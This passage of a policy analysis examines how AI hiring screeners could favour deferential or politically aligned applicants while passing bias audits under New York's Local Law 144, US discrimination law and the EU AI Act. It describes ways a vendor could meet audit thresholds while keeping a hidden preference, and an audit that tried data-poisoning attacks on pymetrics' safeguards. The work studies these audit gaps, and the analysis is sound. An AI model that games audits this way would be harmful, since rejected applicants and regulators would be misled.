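Sometimes this adjustment will remove the steering too. If the vendor deletes deferential phrasing because it is the feature most closely correlated with sex, the screener may lose its means of recognising deferential people. But a smaller change can be enough. In the 60/40 case, the screener selects 112 women and 88 men. Replacing one deferential woman with one deferential man gives 111 and 89, an impact ratio of 0.802, which passes. Alternatively, the vendor could weaken the preference so that deferential people are three and a half times as likely to be selected instead of four times. That also raises the ratio to 0.8, without treating men and women differently.

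A screener can select men and women at equal rates and still favor deferential applicants. Suppose it selects 28.6% of deferential women and 7.1% of other women, along with 36.4% of deferential men and 9.1% of other men. If 60% of women and 40% of men are deferential, it selects 20% of each sex, and the impact ratio is 1.00. Deferential applicants are still four times as likely to be selected as others of their own sex. The audit table is identical to the one from the case where deference was equally common in both sexes.

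The most direct way to equalise the rates is to rank women and men separately and take the top fifth of each. This is called within-group scoring, and Raghavan and colleagues explain that it preserves the order of candidates within each group. If deferential women outranked other women before, they still would. The US Employment Service once reported scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery this way, as percentiles within ethnic groups, but the Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986 and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibited it. Removing features is a cruder method and may change the order within each sex, so the preference might not stay at exactly four to one. The example proves that a vendor can equalise the rates without reducing the preference, but not that vendors usually do so.

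An audit of pymetrics, which built each client's model from game results of that client's employees, shows how this can happen. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company tested each model on earlier players who had disclosed their sex and race, usually more than 10,000 of them, and searched for a combination of features that predicted well with the least bias. Its rule was to deploy only models with an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Researchers from Northeastern University inspected the code in the summer of 2020 and confirmed that it applied this rule correctly.

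Wilson and colleagues also tried to defeat the safeguards by manipulating the data on the client's employees. For example, they considered that a client could have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as 50 people's. Some of the manipulated data produced models that failed the test, which blocked deployment. In other cases the software adjusted the model until it passed, and they counted this as a failed attack.

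That verdict is correct if the attacker wants to discriminate by sex or race. If the attacker wants to select for temperament, a model that passes could still do so. A model built from one person's games might favour people who play as she does. Wilson and colleagues had agreed with pymetrics not to examine whether the games measured human abilities or whether those abilities mattered to job performance, explaining that, as computer scientists, they were not equipped to judge this. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, and four of the eight authors worked for the company, though according to the paper they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

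Whether a model passes an audit also depends on who is in the test data. Raghavan and Kim warn that a model that selects groups equally in New York may not do so in Atlanta, and that a vendor could improve a group's rate by adding more of its well-qualified members to the dataset. The mix of traits in the test data matters too. If the vendor in the 60/40 case tested its screener on people of whom 55% of the women and 45% of the men were deferential, the ratio would rise from 0.79 to 0.89 with no change to the software. Differences between test data and real applicants may help explain why Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in some positions that used pymetrics.

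### Better statistics for the same groups

The impact ratio is a crude measure even of the group disparities it is supposed to detect. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the four-fifths rule with a gap of half a percentage point, while the second passes despite a gap of 17 points. Researchers have proposed several more informative measures, but these do not detect steering if they compare people only by sex or race.

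In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticise New York's median test for screeners that give scores because it compares groups at only one point in the range. Suppose two groups both average 50, but one has a standard deviation of 5 and the other of 15. Half of each group scores above 50, so New York's measure gives a perfect 1.00. But an employer that interviews only people who score above 65 would interview about 16% of the more varied group and 0.1% of the other.

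Filippi and colleagues, who worked for the auditing company Holistic AI, propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off, then reporting either the average ratio or the proportion of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. They examined ten models that a recruitment company had trained, using the scores of 77,460 candidates. In three of the 20 combinations of model and protected characteristic, the company's actual cut-off produced a ratio below 0.8 while the median test found no problem.

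These measures would improve an audit by sex, but they would not reveal a preference for deference if deference were equally common among men and women. At any cut-off, the share of a group that passes is still *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*), with *a* and *b* now being the shares of deferential and other people who score above that cut-off. If *p*, the deferential share of the group, is the same for both sexes, the pass rate is too. Both of the proposed measures would remain at 1 even if the screener added 20 points to every deferential person's score.

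Dividing applicants into smaller groups can reveal selection for a trait in some cases. Imagine two racial groups, each with equal numbers of men and women. In the first, 60% of women and 40% of men are deferential, and in the second these percentages are reversed. Half of each sex and half of each race are then deferential, so separate audits by sex and by race would both give a ratio of 1.00. A table that combined sex and race would show selection rates of 22.4% and 17.6%, and the screener would fail with a ratio of 0.79. But such a table has fewer people in each row, which makes its ratios less reliable, and it still misses the selection if deference is equally common in every row.

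An auditor could also check whether the screener's predictions are accurate. Raghavan and Kim recommend that developers use their training data to test whether a score means the same thing for different groups and whether the model is equally accurate for each. These tests would catch a screener that chose people at random. They might miss one that favoured deference, because developers often measure accuracy against supervisors' ratings. If supervisors rate deferential employees more highly, a screener that favours such people will look accurate, and it may look equally accurate for women and men. Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that selection rates have an advantage here, because biased ratings cannot distort them.

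More ambitious methods try to explain why scores differ between groups. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using American population statistics to keep the relationships between sex, race, age, education and experience realistic. They had several AI models score the résumés and estimated how changing an applicant's sex or race would affect the score. They separated the part of the effect that came through education and experience, which an employer may be able to justify, from the part that came through names and addresses, which it usually cannot. They treated the rest as a direct effect of sex or race.

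In six of the 120 cases examined, the direct and indirect effects largely cancelled out, leaving an overall difference close to zero. An ordinary audit would have missed discrimination by sex or race in these cases, let alone by temperament. Separating the effects therefore improves on comparing outcomes, but every effect in the analysis still starts with a change in sex or race. If men and women are equally likely to be deferential, changing an applicant's sex does not change how likely she is to be deferential, so a screener's preference for deference contributes nothing to any of the effects. If women are more deferential, the preference does contribute, but unless the analyst has measured deference separately, it becomes part of the direct effect and looks as though the screener were responding to the applicant's sex.

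In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) examines decisions one at a time. His method changes the features that indicate a person's protected group to those of the advantaged group, leaves features classed as merit alone, and scores the person again. The difference in scores measures how much the protected features affected the score. In one example, the score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, which turned a rejection into an acceptance. When Barach reviewed the 5% of decisions with the largest differences, he found 55% of the people harmed by the protected features, compared with 6% when he chose decisions by group membership. He tested the method on models he trained himself with census and criminal justice data, not on a real hiring system.

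This could help an employer find individual victims of discrimination, but it would not identify an applicant whom the screener rejected for being outspoken. Changing the features that indicate her sex would leave her writing style the same, so her score would not change if the screener had ignored her sex. The method would correctly find no sex discrimination but miss that she was rejected for her temperament.

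### Small preferences at several stages

The preference in these examples is strong, but a much weaker one can have a large effect if it recurs. Suppose the insurer's process has four stages: an initial search, résumé screening, an online assessment and an interview. At each stage, 50% of the remaining deferential candidates pass, compared with 40% of the others. Deferential candidates are then 1.25 times as likely to pass each stage. The trait ratio is exactly 0.8, so every stage would meet a four-fifths test even if an auditor applied the test to deference itself.

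If 500 deferential people and 500 others enter the process, about 31 of the first group and 13 of the second remain after four stages. The 1.25-fold advantage at each stage compounds to about 2.44-fold over four stages, so the deferential share rises from 50% to about 71%. If deference is equally common among women and men at the start, the impact ratio by sex is 1.00 at every stage and overall.

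The calculation assumes that all four stages favour the same trait. If the interviewers liked people who argued with them, the interview would undo some of the earlier selection. But the stages may well favour the same trait if the insurer uses the same language model for several of them, or if each vendor trains its product on ratings by the same managers. Raghavan and Kim similarly warn, in the case of protected groups, that a screening tool can pass its own test while its rankings influence later decisions.

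The insurer could detect the effect by comparing the people who entered the process with those who finished it, since the trait ratio over all four stages is only 0.41. To do so, it would need to know which of its original 1,000 applicants were deferential, including those it rejected at the first stage.

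## New York City's audit law and American discrimination law

An employer can comply with New York City's audit law, Local Law 144, without learning anything about the temperament or politics of the people its screener selects. The law requires a yearly bias audit, publication of the results and notice to candidates. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Federal discrimination law is broader, but an employer rarely has to justify a screener until someone shows that it disadvantages a protected group. A few other laws could apply to some ways of steering selection toward a temperament or political view, but someone would have to notice the steering first.

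### Which screeners the city's law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that condition narrowly. It is met only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the insurer gives a screener's score and a manager's opinion equal weight, it can argue that the law does not apply.

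The definition also requires that a computer determine at least some of the inputs or their weights, so it excludes a keyword filter in which a recruiter chose every term. It probably covers a language model with a prompt, because training determined how much weight the model gives to each part of a résumé.

The law protects only people who have applied for a particular job or are up for promotion. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) confirms that software for searching a résumé bank or inviting applications needs no audit. A search tool could therefore exclude outspoken people before the first stage an auditor examines.

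The auditor must be independent, which means she cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit she cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer must still make sure it took place. One public commenter on New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) warned that auditors are businesses too and might favour large clients if nobody regulates them.

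### What the auditor calculates and the employer publishes

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The ratios compare groups' selection rates if the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, and their "scoring rates" if it gives scores. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the sample median.

The auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if the published summary explains why and still gives the group's size and rate. The 17 Native American women in the rule's résumé-screening example were less than 1% of the applicants, so the auditor could have omitted their ratio, the only one that fails the four-fifths rule.

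Audit data should normally come from real use of the tool, and may combine records from several employers. An employer can rely on other firms' records if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. The firms need not have been hiring for the same type of job, even though a tool can treat a group well in one position and badly in another, as Bommasani and colleagues found with pymetrics. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no standards.

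An audit is valid for one year. The rule does not require an earlier audit when a vendor replaces the language model in its product, even though two models can show different preferences when given the same prompt.

Before using the tool, the employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which "job qualifications and characteristics" the tool will assess. Candidates may ask for an alternative process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

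Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit finds a very low ratio can publish it and keep using the tool without violating the law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Employers face penalties for skipping the audit, the publication or the notice. The penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

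### The "culture fit" example

The rule's second example shows how little an audit can reveal about a tool's purpose. An employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor tabulates the results. The department made up the figures to demonstrate the method. These are five of the 14 combinations of sex and race:

| Group | Applicants | Share above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
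| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 12 | 58.3% | 0.78 |
| White women | 20 | 40% | 0.53 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

Ten of the 14 combinations have ratios below 0.8, and Asian women have the lowest, at 0.33. The groups are tiny, so this would be weak evidence of discrimination even if the data were real. Three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, and one more would have raised their ratio to 0.44. But an auditor who saw such figures in a real audit would have good reason to ask what the score measured.

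The rule does not require the auditor to ask. The example ends with the tables and a note that the tool also assessed 15 people of unknown sex or race. The auditor could even combine scores from a law firm and a toy shop, although fitting in at one may have little to do with fitting in at the other.

Low ratios might at least lead to a lawsuit in which the employer had to explain the score. With equal ratios, the employer would not have faced that pressure, even if the score measured deference.

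The rule also covers tools that sort people by "leadership styles". The auditor repeats the calculations for each style to check whether the tool assigns it to some groups more often than others. Suppose a tool labels 60% of the insurer's applicants "supportive" and 40% "directive", with the same split among men and women. Both styles then have an impact ratio of 1.00 by sex. The insurer could interview only the supportive applicants, and its interview rates for men and women would still be equal. Because the tool has already recorded the trait, anyone with the records could calculate a trait ratio in minutes, but the rule does not require it.

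The notice to candidates comes closest to addressing traits, because it must name the characteristics that the tool assesses. An employer could probably satisfy this by writing "culture fit", since the rule does not require a definition. A notice posted on the employer's website need not be specific to a position. A preference that the employer does not know about will not appear in the notice.

### Compliance and enforcement

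Few employers seem to publish audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. This does not prove that the others broke the law. They may not have used a covered tool, or may have decided that theirs was not covered, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

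Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or concluded that the law did not apply to them, so the published audits are a poor guide to screeners in general.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one instance of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential instances in the same material. When the auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department that enforces the law.

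The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of tools. A demonstration might lead an inspector to ask what a score measures. Complaints are a poor way to discover steering, because a rejected applicant can see that a notice is missing from a website but not that the screener also rejected most of the other outspoken applicants.

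A newer city law, *Local Law 25 of 2026* (New York City Council, 2026), requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could cover more than race and sex.

### When federal law requires an employer to validate a test

The Uniform Guidelines require an employer to validate a selection procedure only if it has an adverse impact, although they encourage everyone to use valid procedures. The EEOC's text treats a procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or meets an alternative requirement.

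This order follows from the purpose of Title VII, which is to forbid discrimination on particular grounds, not unwise hiring in general. A court has no general power to ask whether an employer's hiring methods are sensible, so the plaintiff must first show a disparity to give it a reason to examine them.

Validation, when it does happen, could reveal which traits a tool selects for. One accepted method is to show that a test measures characteristics important for success in the job. An employer using this method for "culture fit" would have to identify the characteristic, show that the score measured it, and show that it mattered for success in the job. Mondaq's *EEOC Releases New AI Guidance For Employers* (2023) reports that the agency listed software for scoring "cultural fit" among the tools to which the guidelines applied, and advised employers to validate such tools, but again only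 where they had an adverse impact.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a favourable final result does not defeat a disparate-impact claim against one step of a selection process. In that case, 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that this answered the complaint. The Court disagreed because the people who had failed the test were entitled to an equal chance at that stage. Plaintiffs can therefore challenge a single screener when an employer uses several, but they still have to begin with a disparity between protected groups at that step.

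Federal law can sometimes restrict selection on an unprotected trait when it is correlated with a protected one. Title VII does not protect people with criminal records, for example, but the EEOC had warned employers since 2012 that rejecting them could disproportionately exclude applicants of some races or national origins, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Arrest and Conviction Records* (2026). The agency recommended considering each person's circumstances and whether the record mattered for the job.

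A similar argument could work against a preference for deference if women were much more deferential than men and the screener therefore rejected many more men. A rejected man could then challenge it as sex discrimination. An outspoken woman rejected by the same screener would have a harder time making that claim, because women as a group had benefited.

### The federal retreat since 2025

Federal agencies have been abandoning even this indirect protection. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing them to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. The EEOC reportedly ordered its staff to close all complaints based on disparate impact by September 2025, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). In June 2026 the EEOC adopted a national enforcement plan that prioritizes cases of intentional discrimination.

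The Justice Department's opinion against the guidelines, issued the same month, would also make disparate-impact claims much harder to win. An employer would only have to show that a practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). Courts would presume that common requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks were related to the job. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that caused a smaller disparity.

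Under that standard, an employer could easily defend a preference for deference. Managers find deferential employees convenient, and many would sincerely call them helpful. The employer might never need evidence that deferential people handle insurance claims better.

The opinion does not bind the courts (Mondaq, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026), and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact cases without the EEOC's support. But an applicant rarely has data on the other applicants, so losing a public investigator matters even where the law has not changed.

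Other agencies have already dropped the guidelines. The federal personnel office removed references to them from civil service regulations in July 2026, and the Labor Department rescinded its version for government contractors effective October 26, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC's version remains in force until a final rule replaces it. In its agenda, the agency projected that it would publish that rule in November 2026 and that the rule would take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race and sex.

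New York's audit depends on another federal document, the EEO-1 report, for its sex and race categories. Larger private employers use this form to tell the EEOC how many people of each sex and race they employ. On November 9, 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to abolish the form, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). If the rule takes effect, the city may have to write its own list of categories to avoid disputes about what its law requires.

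Data on race and sex could also become harder to obtain. The EEOC now regards collecting it as a possible aid to discrimination, and Duane Morris warns that employers who do so when no law requires it run a real risk. The city does not let auditors use software to guess candidates' race or sex, so employers that stop asking would have to rely on other firms' records or on test data. The public would then learn less about how those employers treat their own applicants.

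Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 require notice when employers use AI in employment decisions and prohibit discriminatory uses, including those with a discriminatory effect (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). New Jersey has adopted disparate-impact rules that address automated hiring tools. These laws give applicants another way to challenge disparities between protected groups, but a screener that selects for traits such as deference or ideology without producing such a disparity would satisfy them too.

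### Laws that protect politics and other named traits

Some laws protect political affiliation or activity directly. A plaintiff suing under one of them does not need to show any difference between races or sexes.

| Law | What an employer may not do | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civil service law | Discriminate for or against applicants or employees because of political affiliation | Does not cover political appointments |
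| District of Columbia Human Rights Act | Refuse to hire someone because of political affiliation | Defines this as belonging to or endorsing a party |
| California Labor Code, sections 1101 and 1102 | Adopt policies that control employees' political activities or affiliations | Refers to employees, not applicants |
| New York Labor Law, section 201-d | Refuse to hire someone because of lawful political activity outside work | Covers running for office, campaigning and fundraising, but not opinions |

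The California limit may matter less than it seems, because in 1979 the state's supreme court allowed a challenge to a company's hiring practices to proceed under these sections. New York's limit is more serious. An applicant may have a claim if a screener rejects her because her résumé mentions volunteering for a candidate, but probably not if it rejects her for politics it inferred from the newspaper she used to work for. The New York statute also protects lawful recreational activities, so a screener that marked people down for a particular hobby might violate it.

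Most of these laws prohibit acting "because of" politics. An employer that instructs a screener to reject Republicans clearly does so, but if a language model tends to reject them without the employer's knowledge, the employer may argue that it had no political motive. The District of Columbia's law is more promising for plaintiffs because it also prohibits practices that have a discriminatory effect. A plaintiff there could in principle calculate impact ratios by party.

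An applicant suing over political bias would need to know which applicants belonged to which party, and employers don't usually ask. Her lawyer could obtain the employer's hiring records in the lawsuit and match them with public voter registrations, but many people register with no party and some are registered with one they no longer support. She would also need a reason to sue, which a rejection email would not give her. A campaign organisation would be in a better position if it noticed that the same employer kept rejecting its former volunteers, as would a researcher who submitted matched applications.

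None of the laws in the table protects deference as such. Federal civil service law comes closest, because another of its provisions forbids discrimination based on conduct that does not affect anyone's performance at work. An agency that rejected people for having been outspoken elsewhere could violate this provision if their outspokenness did not harm their work. The applicant would have to prove both what the screener responded to and that it was irrelevant to performance. The provision does not apply to private employers.

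Legislatures can protect other traits by naming them. Wisconsin generally forbids employers to reject people because of an arrest or conviction record unless the offence is substantially related to the job. The state's civil rights agency considers a theft conviction relevant to work as a cashier, while a drunk driving conviction is relevant to driving a truck but probably not to cashier work. The law requires this connection to the job even when there is no racial disparity. Because courts keep records of convictions, the law is easier to apply to them than it would be to deference.

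### Credit reports and rights to an explanation

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 could cover a wider range of traits. It regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. It defines a consumer report to include information about a person's character and personal characteristics, as well as her credit. An employer must get her permission before obtaining such a report and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She can also ask the reporting company for her file and dispute errors.

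In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, the vendor of Match Score, in a California court. They argue that its assessments are consumer reports and allege that it scored applicants without giving them the rights that come with such reports. Eightfold has said that it uses data that candidates share or that its customers provide. The applicants' theory does not depend on race or sex. If the courts accept it, applicants could see some of the information that screeners now use without applicants' knowledge.

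An applicant who saw a low score for "fit" might suspect a problem, but she could not tell from one report whether the vendor consistently marked down outspoken people. Showing that would require comparing many applicants' reports and measuring how outspoken each applicant was. Lawyers for a large class of applicants might be able to do this, because they could demand everyone's scores from the vendor. The right to correct errors would not help much, since an employer can reject someone for an irrelevant trait even when the report is accurate. The Act also concerns reports from outside companies, so it probably would not apply to an employer that ran its own prompt on applicants' résumés.

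Colorado and Connecticut passed laws on automated decisions in 2026. Starting in 2027, rules adopted by California's privacy regulator will give people more information about automated decisions, including hiring decisions. California's civil rights regulations also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. These records would help an investigator who already suspected steering.

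Laws of this kind usually rely on notice, access to information and some account of the reasons for a decision. How much these help in detecting steering depends on the quality of the explanation. An explanation such as "Your experience was a weaker match than other candidates'" would be useless. A list of the features that lowered the score would be better, but a language model's explanation of its own answer may not identify what produced it. Even an accurate explanation covers only one person. A regulator with enough staff could collect thousands of explanations and look for a pattern, but it would have to think of checking for deference.

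### The case for a narrow law

New York had good reasons to limit its audit to race and sex. American employers have used roughly the same categories in federal reports for decades, and candidates know how to answer questions about them. The impact ratio takes minutes to calculate and requires no access to the tool's code, and courts and employers broadly understand what it means. Two auditors with the same records should produce the same table.

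An audit for deference would have none of these advantages. The city would have to define deference and choose a way to measure it, and applicants who took a questionnaire would have an incentive to give the answer they thought the employer wanted. An audit for political outlook would be even more intrusive. Asking applicants which party they support, to prove that the employer ignores it, would give the employer information it is better off not having.

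The department's record is also a reason to be cautious about asking it to judge whether a trait is relevant to a nurse's or a claims handler's work. It had trouble finding faults in 32 audits that were largely standard tables. Judging relevance would take much more expertise, and the employer would often know the work better than the inspector.

A broader duty would also burden employers. The Justice Department objected that a validity study under the guidelines must document between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on its type, according to Mondaq's article on the department's retreat from disparate impact. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one year, and complained that ten business days' notice alone would delay hiring. Another commenter pointed out that nobody audits a recruiter who glances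 at a CV for ten seconds and rejects it on instinct. If the rules for software became too demanding, some employers would go back to screening CVs this way, and applicants might be no better off.

These arguments justify keeping the compulsory tables short, but they are a weaker defence of letting an employer publish a "culture fit" audit without defining the term. The city could require a one-paragraph definition and a reference to any evidence that the score predicts good work. Neither requires collecting more data about applicants. If a tool already sorts people by leadership style, the employer could also publish how often it advanced people with each style.

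Such disclosures would help only with preferences that the employer or vendor knows about. If a language model favoured deferential applicants and nobody had tested it for this, its owner could meet every disclosure requirement without reporting the preference.

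## What the EU AI Act requires of hiring systems

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than American law to requiring companies to examine what a screener selects for. The company behind a hiring system must look for risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination over political opinion, and document what the system optimises for. But the company largely decides for itself which risks to examine, and most of its duties start only on 2 December 2027. A company that takes the Act seriously has good reason to test its screener for political bias, but much less reason to test whether it favours deferential people.

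### Which hiring systems are high-risk

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts heavier duties on AI systems that could do more harm. It bans a few practices outright. "High-risk" systems, the next tier, face the strictest duties, set out in Articles 8 to 27, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. A system is classed as high-risk based on its intended use, so a regulator doesn't need evidence that it has harmed anyone.

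Point 4 of the Act's Annex III lists the high-risk uses of AI in employment. The first half covers recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The second half covers decisions about promotion, termination and other terms of work, monitoring of workers' performance and behaviour, and software that allocates tasks based on "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Traits therefore help determine which systems are high-risk, but no article of the Act requires anyone to report selection rates by trait.

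One example in the European Commission's *Employment* is a scheduler that ranks workers for shifts and lowers a worker's priority if she declines a "priority offer", which comes close to rewarding compliance openly. Another tool ranks job candidates partly on their "social and emotional competencies" and sorts them into "high fit" and "low fit". The Commission warns that this tool could exclude candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities. A third tool checks applicants' backgrounds and flags "controversial online activity", which could easily include political posts. All three are high-risk, but the Commission does not mention selection for temperament or politics as a problem with any of them.

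Some tools fall outside the high-risk category because they don't materially influence the hiring decision. Examples are software that schedules interviews or checks whether a lawyer belongs to the bar. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, explains that this exception never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's behaviour or likely performance at work, so almost any screener that scores applicants profiles them.

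The definition is broader than New York's in two ways. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) points out that a tool can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The insurer could not avoid the Act by giving the screener's score and a manager's opinion equal weight. The Commission's examples of high-risk tools also include those that search CV databases for candidates, which New York exempts.

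Angene was describing the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national authorities are expected to follow them.

The Act places most duties on the "provider", which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and fewer on the "deployer", which uses it. An employer that writes a prompt to turn a general chatbot into a résumé screener probably becomes a provider, because it has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. A small firm could easily take on a provider's duties without realising it.

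### Dates, older systems and missing standards

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The main reasons it gave were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new date is fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

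The duties apply to screeners already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and the vendor can keep selling the same type and model to new customers. A screener that goes on sale in November 2027 and strongly favors deferential people could therefore stay outside these rules for years. If public authorities use it, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, but the Omnibus does not settle this.

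The late standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards on risk management and bias, which could determine what many vendors test for. If the bias standard requires vendors to compare people by sex, race, age and disability, a vendor could follow it completely without ever comparing them by politics.

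### How far European law protects belief and opinion

The Act refers to the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, religion or belief, disability, age and "political or any other opinion". A provider looking for risks to fundamental rights therefore has many more grounds to consider than an auditor in New York.

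Political opinion has weaker protection when a rejected applicant wants to sue. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so she would probably need a directive or a national law as well to sue a private employer. Directive 2000/78 prohibits discrimination at work on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and other directives cover sex and race.

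The Court of Justice has interpreted "belief" narrowly. *L.F. v SCRL* (2022) concerned a woman whose traineeship application failed after she refused to take off her headscarf at work. The Court held that the directive protects religious, philosophical and spiritual beliefs, but not political or trade-union beliefs.

Philosophical belief and political opinion can be hard to separate. A screener might mark down an applicant who volunteered for a pacifist organisation. Pacifism can be a philosophical belief, but campaigning for it can also express a political opinion. British judges faced a similar difficulty in applying rules that implemented the directive. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), a tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change could be protected. It suggested that belief in a political philosophy such as socialism might be protected too, but doubted that support for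 a party would be. The Court of Justice's later ruling makes the suggestion about political philosophies hard to follow inside the EU.

National law fills part of the gap. France and the Netherlands, for example, forbid employers to discriminate over political opinion. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has also required states to offer some protection. In *Redfearn v United Kingdom* (2012), it ruled that Britain should have given a driver a way to challenge his dismissal, which followed his election as a councillor for the far-right British National Party.

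Deference has no comparable protection, because it is a way of dealing with people rather than a belief. An applicant rejected for being outspoken could argue that the Charter's open-ended list of discrimination grounds covers her, or that the rejection interferes with her freedom of expression. But neither argument is likely to succeed against a private employer choosing its own staff.

A claim of indirect discrimination has better prospects. Directive 2000/78 restricts neutral practices that disadvantage people with a disability or of a particular age, unless the employer can justify them. Some autistic people write more bluntly than employers expect, so if a screener rewarded deferential wording, an autistic applicant might be able to claim discrimination based on disability, which New York's audit does not cover.

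### A vendor whose screener favours deferential applicants

Suppose a vendor trains a screener for claims handlers on supervisors' ratings from several insurers. The supervisors rated deferential people more highly, so the screener favours applications with deferential wording. Neither the vendor nor its customers know this. To put the product on the EU market after 2 December 2027, the vendor must prepare these records:

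| Record | Where the preference could appear | What the vendor has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-management file (Article 9) | In the list of risks | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Data-governance record (Article 10) | In the assumption that ratings measure good work | Biases that threaten those interests or lead to unlawful discrimination |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | In the account of what the screener optimises for | Whether the account is complete, not whether the screener has unintended preferences |
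| Logs (Article 12) | In the scores, if someone matches them with the applications | Whether the system records relevant events |
| Instructions for employers (Article 13) | Under known limitations | Known or foreseeable risks, and results for particular groups "when appropriate" |
| Accuracy results (Article 15) | In errors about outspoken people who do the job well | Accuracy by a suitable measure, which could be the supervisors' ratings |
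| Monitoring plan (Article 72) | In data on whom employers select | Whether the product still meets the Act's requirements |
| Declaration of conformity and entry in the EU database | Probably nowhere | Whether the vendor has completed the steps above |

Article 9 leaves the vendor considerable discretion, because it covers only "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks. Political bias arguably qualifies, because the Charter names political opinion and researchers have published evidence of a political slant in language models' output. A vendor using such a model would struggle to call the risk unforeseeable.

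A preference for deferential candidates is harder to classify as a risk under the Act. If customers used the product to hire safety inspectors, the vendor might have to treat the preference as a risk to safety. If they used it only to hire claims handlers, the vendor could reasonably leave the preference off its list of risks.

Article 10 requires the vendor to record its assumptions about what its data measure. The vendor would therefore have to write down that supervisors' ratings represent good work, which is the assumption that allowed the preference into the system. A careful employee or inspector might then ask for more useful evidence, such as how quickly and correctly highly rated people settled claims. But Article 10 does not expressly require comparing ratings with such evidence, and a vendor whose figures for men and women look fine may see no reason to pay for the comparison.

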